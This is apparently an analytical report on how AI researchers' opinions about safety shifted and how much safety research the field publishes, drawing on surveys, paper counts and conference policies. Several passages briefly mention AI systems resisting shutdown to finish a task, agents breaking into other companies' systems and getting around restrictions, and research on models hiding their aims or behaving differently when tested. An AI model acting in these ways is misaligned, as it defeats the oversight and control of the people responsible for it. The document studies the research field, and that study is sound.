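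At the end of September, Hinton joined OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic in a paper on AI that automates its own development. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they think such systems could make a year's progress in a few weeks. They also say this is far from certain, because a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it.

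### Prominent researchers who disagree

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, argued that it was too early to discuss how to make human-level AI safe, because nobody yet had a design for a machine even as capable as a dog. He thinks language models are too poor at planning and at understanding the physical world to lead to human-level AI. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, which he attributes to evolution in social animals. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet aircraft safe, by building it, testing it and fixing its faults.

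Stuart Russell argues that a system with no wish to dominate may still resist being switched off, just to finish its task. LeCun answers that designers can build in constraints that prevent this, and the two sides still disagree about how reliable such constraints would be. LeCun's argument about timing has weakened more. Whether or not it held for the language models of 2023, OpenAI's agents in 2026 were capable enough to break into another company's systems, and engineers can study how to prevent that without a design for human-level AI.

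Andrew Ng, who had earlier compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, said in October 2023 that large companies were promoting fear of extinction from AI to bring about regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. This may be true of some company heads, but it hardly applies to Hinton, who had left Google, or to Bengio, a university professor.

Researchers in AI ethics objected for a different reason. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms to actual people, such as the exploitation of workers. Scientific American lists discrimination, privacy and labour rights among the problems that critics think get too little attention because of this focus. People who agree with these critics can still want more safety research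 as ESPAI defines it.

### Opinion before and after May 2023

ESPAI had one wave in 2022, before the endorsements, and another in 2023, after them. Both asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table combines Grace and colleagues' results for both waves with the fuller 2022 results in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

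| Answer | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Society should give safety research more or much more priority | 68% | 70% |
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 48% | 38% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, average | 14% | 9% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the field's most important | 58% | 54% |
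| Concerns about AI are due to misunderstanding, largely or almost entirely | 59% | 55% |

In the first four rows, support for safety research hardly changed, and estimates of the risk fell or stayed the same. Both should have risen if Hinton and Bengio had quickly won over many of their colleagues. Support had room to grow, because 20% of respondents in 2022 answered "about the same" and 11% wanted less.

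The fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be sampling error. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the change is 2.3 percentage points, less than a quarter of the fall. The four-point change in the last row could easily be chance.

The average answer fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 while the median stayed at 5%, so most of the change must have been among the more worried half of respondents. In 2022, a quarter of respondents answered 0% and another quarter answered 5% or less. Together they added at most 1.25 points to the average, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 25%. In 2023, the more worried half can have averaged at most 18%. Grace and colleagues also found that answers had moved slightly away from extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so respondents had not simply become more hopeful.

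These shares also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but between 41% and 51% gave at least that chance on three questions that asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording for the question in the table, so wording cannot explain the fall. Still, neither percentage precisely measures how many researchers are seriously worried.

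### Other causes of the change

Some of the fall may be due to people who abandoned the 2022 questionnaire. The question about outcomes was meant for everyone, but only 76% of participants answered it in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. If those who left early were half as likely as the others to give a high estimate, the 2022 share among all participants would have been 42%, and more than half of the fall would disappear. Early leavers could explain the whole fall only if no more than about 7% of them would have given a high estimate, which is hard to believe.

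The four venues added in 2023 could also have lowered the figure. If opinions at NeurIPS and ICML had not changed since 2022, only 24% of authors at the new venues would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, half the rate at NeurIPS and ICML. Such a large gap seems unlikely, because the two groups' forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task differed by only about three months. A smaller gap is quite possible, and could also have hidden a rise in support for safety research at NeurIPS and ICML. If support there had climbed to 75%, support of 63% at the new venues would still have produced a total of 70%. AI Impacts could check both possibilities by publishing the 2023 answers of NeurIPS and ICML authors separately.

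The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a bigger problem for the comparison, since it could have moved opinion either way. Forecasts of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between the two waves, which gave researchers a reason to worry more. But many of them had also spent months using a chatbot that invented references and failed at simple puzzles, which may have made extinction seem less likely. The table would show the same ten-point fall in the share of high estimates if this experience lowered the share by 10 points and the endorsements had no effect, or if it lowered the share by 15 points and the endorsements raised it by 5.

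Researchers usually separate the effect of endorsements from that of other events by finding a comparison group that lived through the same events but never heard the endorsements, then subtracting its change in opinion from everyone else's. No such group exists here, because by October 2023 almost every machine learning author must have heard the news about Hinton and both open letters.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would help with some of these problems. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, to compare the same researchers' answers over time. Asking that panel again after May 2023 would have removed the effect of new venues and new authors, though not that of ChatGPT. An experiment could isolate the influence of famous names more directly. A random half of respondents would read the Center for AI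 Safety's sentence with its list of signatories, the other half would read the sentence alone, and both would then answer the priority question.

Slightly fewer respondents put concerns about AI down to misunderstanding in 2023 than before, which suggests that alarming statements from famous people didn't make other researchers more sceptical. However, the question doesn't specify whose concerns it means, and Grace and colleagues think respondents may have had the general public in mind.

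The comparison doesn't show what effect the endorsements had, but it makes it unlikely that they quickly won over much of the field, because something else would have had to cancel out that change almost exactly. Much of the shift in opinion had come earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose by 19 points, and the share of authors who thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI rose from 8% to 27%.

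Slower effects would not show up in a survey taken five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement. A student who read the statement in 2023 might choose a thesis topic in 2024 and answer a questionnaire as a published author in 2026. In the survey that Sandle reported this November, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, but by then they had also seen three more years of progress and the incidents of last summer.

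### What researchers could say openly

An endorsement can also make researchers more willing to voice concerns they already hold. A researcher who already thought the risk serious may have kept quiet for fear of looking naive, and would have felt much safer speaking up once two Turing Award winners had done so. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the introduction to its statement that people can find it difficult to speak about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it and also knows that the others hold it.

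Social psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately hold one opinion but wrongly think that most of the others hold a different one. Members act on what they think the others believe, and this reinforces the mistake. In a study at Princeton in the early 1990s, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

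Suppose Marta, the invented doctoral student, works in a group of ten, seven of whom want more safety research. Each of the seven thinks only one or two colleagues agree, so nobody mentions it at group meetings, and everyone takes the silence to mean the others are not interested. Then the head of the group reads about Hinton and says over lunch that Hinton has a point. Within a month the subject comes up every week and somebody has proposed a project. A confidential survey would have found 70% support before and after the lunch.

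This account fits the ESPAI figures well, since public statements about AI risk multiplied in 2023 while answers to the confidential survey barely changed. But the people who sign open letters differ from those who answer ESPAI. Signatories choose to sign, and those behind the July 2026 appeal worked for AI companies, whereas most of the conference authors ESPAI surveys are academics. The account also fits Hinton and Bengio less well, because their beliefs changed along with their public statements. Both said that recent progress had changed their minds about how soon very capable AI might arrive.

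If the endorsements made the subject respectable, they did so unevenly. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed academics in 2025, more than two years after Hinton left Google, and some still described self-improving AI as risky to bring up, while people at the leading companies discussed it regularly.

Prominent researchers also make claims about what their colleagues believe. In May 2023 LeCun wrote that the most common reaction of AI researchers to prophecies of doom was "face palming". That October, 58% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so most did not dismiss the danger. LeCun was probably more accurate about how researchers react to public discussion of the risk, since 55% of respondents thought people's concerns came largely from misunderstanding.

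### How well language researchers knew their colleagues' opinions

Detecting pluralistic ignorance requires asking people both what they think and what they believe others think. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked both in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey they ran in May and June 2022, a year before the endorsements. They surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced much of the work behind today's chatbots.

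The target group was everyone with at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The team counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327 (about 5%) responded. They agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, with no neutral option, and then guessed what share of respondents in the target group would agree. For each guess they picked one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, and the team averaged the midpoints.

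| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
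| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from related disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

Researchers badly misjudged one another's views on some subjects. They thought nearly half of their colleagues expected larger models to solve almost everything, but only about one in six did. They also greatly underestimated how many wanted more work with other disciplines. More than 80% did, but only 11% guessed that support was that high.

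On AGI and catastrophe, however, the average guess was within two percentage points of the actual figure. If there had been pluralistic ignorance, with a majority thinking itself a minority, guesses on the priority of understanding AGI would have been well below 58%. Language researchers as a group seem to have known in 2022 that their colleagues were divided about AGI, so they would have learned little about the balance of opinion from famous signatories.

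This is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of the account, but an accurate average can hide a lot of individual error. Michael and colleagues report that guesses missed the true figure by about 20 points on a typical question, and that the most confident respondents did worst. When asked how many of their colleagues thought governments should regulate NLP, respondents guessed 35% on average, close to the true 41%, yet 31% of them guessed no more than a fifth. If the same is true of AGI, some researchers who took it seriously in 2022 thought that almost none of their colleagues did, while others overestimated how many did.

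People who have no idea also tend to guess near the middle of the scale. A guess of 56% then looks well informed if the truth is 58% and badly wrong if it is 82%, so some of the largest errors in the table may only reflect uncertainty. This explanation is less likely for the catastrophe question, because the average guess of 37% is well below the middle.

The sample is another weakness. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the ACL's members, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter, where arguments about AGI were common. Researchers who followed those arguments probably knew more about the range of opinion than others. The catastrophe statement was also vague. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary one organiser posted on an online forum, mentions that some respondents were thinking of a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and sets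 off a weapons launch, which is very different from Russell's problem. One reader says in the comments that they had expected fewer language researchers to take AGI seriously, so outsiders may have misjudged the field more than its own members did.

Michael and colleagues ask why researchers do so little interdisciplinary work when 82% of them want more of it, and suggest that few know how to get useful results from it. Safety research may face a similar problem, since few of Gates's interviewees who were interested in alignment felt ready to start.

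Michael and colleagues also point out that young researchers may avoid an important topic because they fear that the community does not value it and that reviewers will reject a paper on it. Researchers who know what their colleagues think can still have reason to worry about review. If 58% of researchers consider AGI a priority and a conference picks three reviewers at random, the chance that all three consider it a priority is 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58, or about 20%. About four papers in five would have at least one reviewer who does not. Such a reviewer may still judge the work fairly, but a student who needs acceptances to get a job has reason to be careful.

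Repeating the survey now would show whether the endorsements reduced that caution. The organisers could ask respondents what they think, what they guess others think, and whether they would present a paper on extinction risk at a job interview. Nobody asked that last question in 2022, so the organisers would also have to ask how respondents would have answered it then, and people remember their past hesitations poorly.

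## How much safety work researchers publish and what their profession rewards

In autumn 2023, 70% of the authors who answered ESPAI's priority question wanted society to prioritize safety research more. That year, 1.5% of the papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were about AI safety. By 2026 the share had risen to 8.3%, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count posted on the forum LessWrong. Other counts range from about 2% to 20% because they use different definitions of safety and different denominators.

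### Counting safety papers

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that draws on a database of hundreds of millions of articles. Its *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles were published from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled within each period, but safety made up about 2% of AI research in both because the rest of AI was growing too.

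A rough calculation from ETO's latest data puts the share nearer 3%. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same years, roughly 10% of AI research, so there were about 2 million AI articles. Dividing 56,000 by 2 million gives 2.8%. ETO revised its database between editions, so the apparent rise from 2% may not be real growth.

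ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal side effects in real use. This includes robustness, explainability and bias, but excludes research agendas and polls of researchers, so neither *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nor ESPAI would normally count. ETO's staff first labelled some articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept each rule that was right about at least 74% of the articles it selected. They used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set to sort the rest. ETO calls the results estimates because the classifier sometimes counts unrelated work.

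The LessWrong count covers fewer papers and uses a narrower definition. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 on, using their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety (mainly the risks of very capable systems), reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general work.

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
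|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports nearly the same rise at ten conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both counts include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, use the same four classes, and rely on DeepSeek language models. They therefore probably share some errors, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than agreement between independent counts would be.

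Silva first uses a cheap model to screen every abstract, keeping doubtful cases. A second model then reads the 3,172 possible safety papers and drops those that mention safety only in passing, which leaves 2,182. To test this second step, Silva ran a model from another company on a sample, and the two models gave the same verdict on 85% of papers. But most papers pass, so random verdicts with the same pass rates would have matched on about 72%. The models' agreement was therefore a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Deciding whether safety is a real aim of a paper or a passing mention is the least reliable judgement in the count, and it matters most for ESPAI's definition, which classifies research by its purpose.

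Broader definitions usually give larger shares. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language conferences for keywords, counting hate speech, discrimination and factual errors as safety topics. They found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only papers on generative AI, and classes 14% of those from universities and 20% of those from companies as safety and reliability research.

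Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model's judgement to find safety research among 102,329 papers from twelve venues. They classed 2,874 papers as purely safety and another 609 as a mixture of safety and ethics. They use the broad definition of safety from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which includes making models robust to unusual inputs.

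| Count | Papers covered | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, broad definition | English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller, broad definition | Twelve venues, 2020–2025 | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed papers |
| Silva, narrow definition | Ten venues, 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| Silva, narrow definition | Ten venues, 2025 only | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard, broad keywords | Top machine learning and language venues, 2025 | About 12% |
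| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, safety and reliability | Generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | 14% (universities), 20% (companies) |

Two people could agree that about 3% of the field's papers are on safety while counting mostly different papers. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research and found that the screening model had put only 27% of them in the safety class. It had put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning.

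### Stated support and published papers

Support from 70% of researchers is compatible with safety making up 1.5% of papers, because the priority question is about society and sets no target. If all researchers published equally and only the 70% wrote safety papers, about one in fifty of the supporters' papers would have been on safety in 2023, and about one in eight in 2026. Someone who gives an eighth of their work to a subject is arguably doing their part. The real distribution is surely much more uneven, with a few people writing many safety papers and most supporters writing none.

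Opinion and publication also changed at different times. Support for more safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, yet safety papers still made up only 1% of the total in 2022, so favourable opinion was evidently not enough to produce the papers. Support stayed level between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the share of papers nearly tripled the following year.

The submission deadlines for all three 2023 conferences had passed by mid-May, less than six months after ChatGPT's launch and before the Center for AI Safety's statement. The 2024 conferences were therefore the first that either event could have affected much, and we can't tell from the dates alone which mattered more. The topics of the safety papers suggest that the new models mattered more than the statement. Silva found that over half of the few safety papers in 2020 were about understanding how models work. By 2025,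 60% were about attacking or constraining models, especially chatbots, which students can do only if they have chatbots to work on. Hinton and Bengio may still have made reviewers more willing to accept such work.

The published topics also differ from what specialists say they want. The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed ranked tests for deception and for dangerous capabilities near the top, although only three or four people rated each of those areas. Among 69,290 papers, Silva found 14 on scheming and deception and 11 on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Adding papers on AI control (keeping a system safe even if it is working against its operators) and biological risk brings the total to 28. The LessWrong count for the same four topics is 101, partly because it includes 2026.

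Silva goes too far in concluding that the catastrophic risks used to argue publicly for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. Many researchers study interpretability or alignment training because they fear a catastrophe, and these two topics make up more than half of the safety papers Silva counted. Companies and specialist institutes also publish many dangerous-capability tests in their own reports, which counts of conference papers leave out.

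### Who writes the new safety papers

No published study shows whether the growth comes mainly from mainstream authors who changed topic or from newcomers who have only worked on safety. Finding out would require tracking individual authors over time, but all of these counts are of papers.

In the LessWrong count, specialist organisations account for little of the growth in safety papers. The people who made the count searched each paper for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could get. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the result much. But the count doesn't show whether the other 804 papers came from experienced researchers in fields such as vision or from first-year students.

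Many people who write on safety or ethics soon stop or have only just started. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written on these topics between 2020 and 2025, and only 4,564 (22%) had written more than one such paper at the twelve venues. Newcomers probably account for much of the growth, because Li and colleagues attribute all of ICLR's growth in papers to more authors.

The two explanations also overlap. A typical paper has a student as first author and a professor as last. If an established professor turns to safety and takes on three students, the professor counts as someone who changed topic and the students count as newcomers, though the professor's decision brought in all four. A useful study would therefore treat first and last authors separately. Researchers could start from the public LessWrong data and look up what each author had published at the same conferences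 before their first safety paper.

### How professional norms act on a choice of topic

Suppose Marta, the invented doctoral student, decides after all to spend her last year on safety. She could try to stop image generators from producing sexual pictures of real people, or try to find out whether a capable AI system might hide its aims from the people who train it. She thinks the second project matters more.

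Her reviewers will want to know what problem she is solving and how they could recognise a solution. The image project meets both requirements easily. For the project on hidden aims, she must first define an aim and say how hiding it differs from not mentioning it. Safety researchers have put much effort into turning such concerns into defined problems. Hendrycks and colleagues presented their four areas as problems "ready for research", and several of Gates's interviewees said they would need a specific question before they could start.

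Topics that are hard to translate in this way have barely grown. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those percentages work out to 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. Silva describes the topic as having almost disappeared, which is true of its share but not of the number of papers. The share fell because researchers published far more on other safety topics.

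Marta next needs a benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare methods. For the image project, she can collect 1,000 forbidden requests and report that her method cuts the number that succeed from 120 to 30. To study hidden aims, she would have to build the test herself and persuade reviewers that it measures the right thing.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and recorded which values each paper presented as a merit of the work. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, reports that they labelled more than 3,500 sentences and that two people labelled 40% of the papers independently, with substantial agreement. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of papers, followed by building on earlier work.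 Only 15 of the 100 papers linked their project to a need in society, and one discussed possible harm.

*Metaethical Perspectives* describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance leads later researchers to work on improving it. This is plausible, but Birhane and colleagues' papers are now old, and what authors write to please reviewers is only indirect evidence of what reviewers reward. In Silva's more recent figures, 94% of safety papers use automated scores as part of their evidence, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and about 1% of safety papers include a study of people.

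Chalkidis and Søgaard think the same preference explains which harms researchers neglect. Toxic text is easy to recognise, and large collections of labelled examples exist. Harm to a user's thinking or mental health may appear only after months of conversations. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on such harms and none on people losing skills because they rely on AI. They blame the pressure to publish and the attraction of "low-hanging fruit", along with regulation, companies' interests and academics' habit of following industry. They admit that this list of causes rests largely on their own impressions.

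Norms about well-posed problems favour questions that fit into a paper, including small parts of problems that nobody is close to solving. The experts consulted by O'Brien and colleagues thought that some deep questions about what goes on inside models were important but out of reach with $10 million and two years. Yet interpretability, which covers those questions, is the largest topic in both conference counts. A student can explain one part of a small network and have a paper within months, even if nobody is close to explaining the whole network.

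Safety articles get more citations on average than AI research in general. ETO counted 28 citations per safety article from 2018 to 2023, and 16 per AI article. But a small share of the papers gets most of the citations. Of the 11,829 American safety articles in ETO's latest data, 1,643 were in the field's most-cited tenth, and these drew about two thirds of all the citations. The other American articles averaged 18 citations, compared with 48 for the whole group. Citations also vary by country, and Indian safety articles averaged 13. ETO's figures are good evidence that safety papers can be highly cited, but they don't show that Marta would gain citations by changing topic.

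The evidence is thinnest for Marta's supervisor and future employers. Hiring committees in computing often use the venue as a sign of quality, as the CRA acknowledges, and a NeurIPS paper on safety has the same venue as one on image generation. This should help Marta if she can get the paper accepted. Nobody has published acceptance rates for safety submissions, and the existing counts include only accepted papers. ICLR makes most rejected submissions public, so somebody could check whether it accepts safety papers as often as other papers with similar scores for technical quality.

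An adviser who knows nothing about alignment can't easily find Marta a good problem or introduce her to people who work on it. Roytburg and Miller say that crossing between safety and ethics has serious social and professional drawbacks, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. But half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both, so the fields are less separate than the 83% suggests. Nobody has similarly measured the divide between safety and the rest of machine learning, which is the one Marta has to cross.

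Finally, a topic can have unwelcome associations. In a 2022 series of posts with Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks explains that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper therefore presented much the same research areas without one. This is one well-placed researcher's judgement, but he acted on it, which makes it better evidence than a casual remark.

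The safety community's own habits may have added to the distance. Silva summarises a 2023 study in which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a lively but insular group that grew up mostly outside universities and has its own terms, reading and goals, and overlapping sources of money. A graduate student could read ten years of NeurIPS papers without encountering the group's terms, reading or goals. Two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, also trace several of its leading ideas to eugenics. A researcher who believes that, or fears that a colleague does, may prefer to work on another topic or call the work something else.

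The field's association with the movement that started it probably deters fewer researchers now. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequent philanthropic funder in the LessWrong count, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of about 2,300 papers, so most people who write safety papers have no visible tie to that movement. If researchers still misjudge their colleagues' views, as pluralistic ignorance would predict, the growing number of safety papers should also correct that mistake.

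Of these influences, the need for a well-posed problem and a way to score results has the best support, because the published topics fit it so well. The evidence for the effects of supervisors, hiring and reputation is mostly testimony. These effects may be just as strong, but conference proceedings don't record the topics that students give up before starting.

### Tracks for safety and alignment

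AAAI has done the most to give safety research a formal place. Its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* announced a track for the 2023 conference devoted to systems that fail under uncertainty. AAAI widened the track the next year to "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI", and for 2025 it announced a track on AI alignment, which it has kept since.

| Conference | Track | Published size |
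|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23, February 2023 | Safe and Robust AI | No figure |
| AAAI-24, February 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | No figure |
| AAAI-25, February–March 2025 | AI Alignment | 586 pages |
| AAAI-26, January 2026 | AI Alignment | One of 48 volumes |
| AAAI-27, February 2027 | AI Alignment | Not yet published |

AAAI does not give submission numbers for the alignment track, but it reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference (AAAI, 2026). The alignment volume of the 2025 proceedings has 586 pages, or about 65 papers at about nine pages each. Silva collected 3,182 AAAI papers from that year, so the alignment track was equal to about 2% of that number.

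The AAAI alignment track's rules may matter more than its size. In the calls for the 2026 and 2027 conferences, the organisers say they want alignment to have the same standing as capabilities research. They ask reviewers to judge whether a paper addresses a problem central to safe AI and whether it engages with earlier alignment work, which main-track reviewers might never consider. The 2027 call adds a criterion that rewards rigorous measurements, datasets and benchmarks, so a student who spends a year on a test for hidden aims could now get credit for the test itself. It also replaces "superintelligence" as a topic with AI systems that improve themselves or carry out AI research.

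AAAI does not transfer papers between its alignment track and its main track, so authors must choose one, and a hiring committee might wonder whether the alignment track is easier to get into. In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. There are also small specialist meetings, such as the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Roytburg and Miller found 130 papers for that conference, compared with more than 10,000 for ICLR.

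### Whether the caution is justified

A mainstream researcher may avoid some safety topics for a good reason: the evidence is poor. Suppose a paper reports that a model hid its aims, in an experiment where the researchers had instructed it to pursue a secret goal. A reviewer can fairly ask what this reveals about models without such instructions. If the researchers can't answer, a reviewer who rejects the paper is applying the same standard as for a paper on image compression. The complaint has some substance, since less than 1% of Silva's safety papers draw on systems in actual use.

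Others object that speculation about unlikely future disasters diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI systems already harm. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and Silva makes a forceful version of it. Silva finds that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, although some safety methods, such as filters for toxic language, wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. The finding is partly due to Silva's definitions, which usually class work on social bias as ethics, but the abstracts of race-focused papers in any class almost never describe racial harm as a safety problem.

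Safety researchers can reply that weak tests are a reason to work on better ones. The AAAI call for 2027 lists as research topics how to know that an evaluation measures what it is supposed to, and what happens to the measurement when a system recognises that it is being tested. Some questions have also become less speculative. In 2016 nobody could observe an AI agent getting around its restrictions outside a toy example, but researchers have had real cases to study since OpenAI's agents broke into other systems this summer. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 52 of the 53 specialists named at least one area they considered both important and open to progress, though specialists would be expected to say this.

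The reply is a good argument against avoiding the subject altogether. It is weaker when a paper makes claims about systems far beyond present ones, because nobody can test those claims yet, and a reviewer's caution about them seems reasonable. But reviewers who reject every untestable paper also discourage the early, clumsy work that eventually leads to tests.

### Ordinary work under a safety label

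As safety research becomes respectable, researchers have more reason to describe their existing work as safety. People have always used the label loosely. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the literature since 2016, found that many of the papers were about safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without causing damage as it learns. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that some people in the field objected to widening the term beyond existential risk, while others welcomed it. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists a paper in the AAAI-26 alignment track on finding interpretable parts in images, which could have appeared under computer vision ten years ago.

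In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A company could train a larger model and announce its higher truthfulness score as progress in safety. ESPAI's definition excludes this kind of progress. If funders and reviewers reward such scores, they support research that would have happened anyway, and the number of safety papers rises without making anyone safer.

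Alignment training is hard to classify as either safety research or product development, because training a chatbot on people's preferences makes it less likely to help a criminal and also makes it a better product. Silva counts 398 papers on such methods. Some of the researchers surely wanted to prevent misuse and others wanted to improve the product, but a reader could not always tell which from the abstracts.

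The share of candidate papers that passed Silva's second stage, which drops papers that mention safety only in passing, rose from roughly a quarter in 2020 to about four fifths in 2025. This is evidence against large-scale relabelling, because the share should have fallen if many authors had merely added a sentence about safety to ordinary papers. But the model classifies papers by their abstracts, and an author who wants the label can write a whole abstract about safety as easily as add a sentence.

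A better check would ignore the stated motive. Researchers could take several hundred safety papers, remove every sentence about why the work matters, and ask specialists how much the remaining methods and results would reduce a particular risk. They could mix in ordinary papers on similar techniques, edited the same way. If the specialists rated the two groups alike, much of the growth since 2023 would be in the use of the safety label. The people who made the LessWrong count considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk but gave up because language models did it badly and people sometimes contradicted one another. Asking about one concrete risk at a time, such as a model that helps somebody make a weapon, might produce more agreement.

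## Evidence on recognition and pay in scientists' choice of topic

Suppose a government has $50 million to spend on getting more mainstream researchers to work on alignment. If pay determines what researchers work on, the government should spend the money on salaries and grants. If recognition (citations, acceptances, prizes and the good opinion of colleagues) determines it, the money will achieve little until top venues readily accept alignment papers and admired researchers write them. The two hypotheses predict different choices of topic when money changes without recognition, or recognition without money.

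| Event | If pay governs | If recognition governs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety grants double, but reviewers judge the papers as before | Many more researchers enter | Few more enter |
| Top venues accept more alignment papers, but funding stays the same | Few more enter | Many more enter |
| An admired researcher turns to alignment and brings no new money | Little change | Students, co-authors and admirers follow |
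| A safety post pays less than other jobs but leads to admired papers | Hard to fill | Easy to fill |

A researcher keeps a salary, but a grant mostly pays for students and computing, so a professor who wins one may take home no more than before. Besides recognition and pay, researchers may also stay with a topic because they know how to work on it. If a generous grant doesn't persuade a researcher to change topics, they may be worried about their reputation, or they may lack the skills for the new topic.

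### Accepting lower pay in order to publish

For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered lower pay than employers that did not. The result held when Stern left out university jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. Average salaries can't show whether scientists give up pay for the chance to publish, because the ablest candidates tend to get both better pay and more freedom.

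Suppose Marta, the doctoral student, has two job offers with the same work, colleagues and city. Company A will pay $200,000 a year and let her publish. Company B will pay $240,000 and keep her results secret. If she refuses B, publishing must be worth at least $40,000 a year to her. It could be worth more, because she might have refused a higher offer too. If B then offers $270,000 and she accepts, publishing is worth at most $70,000 a year to her.

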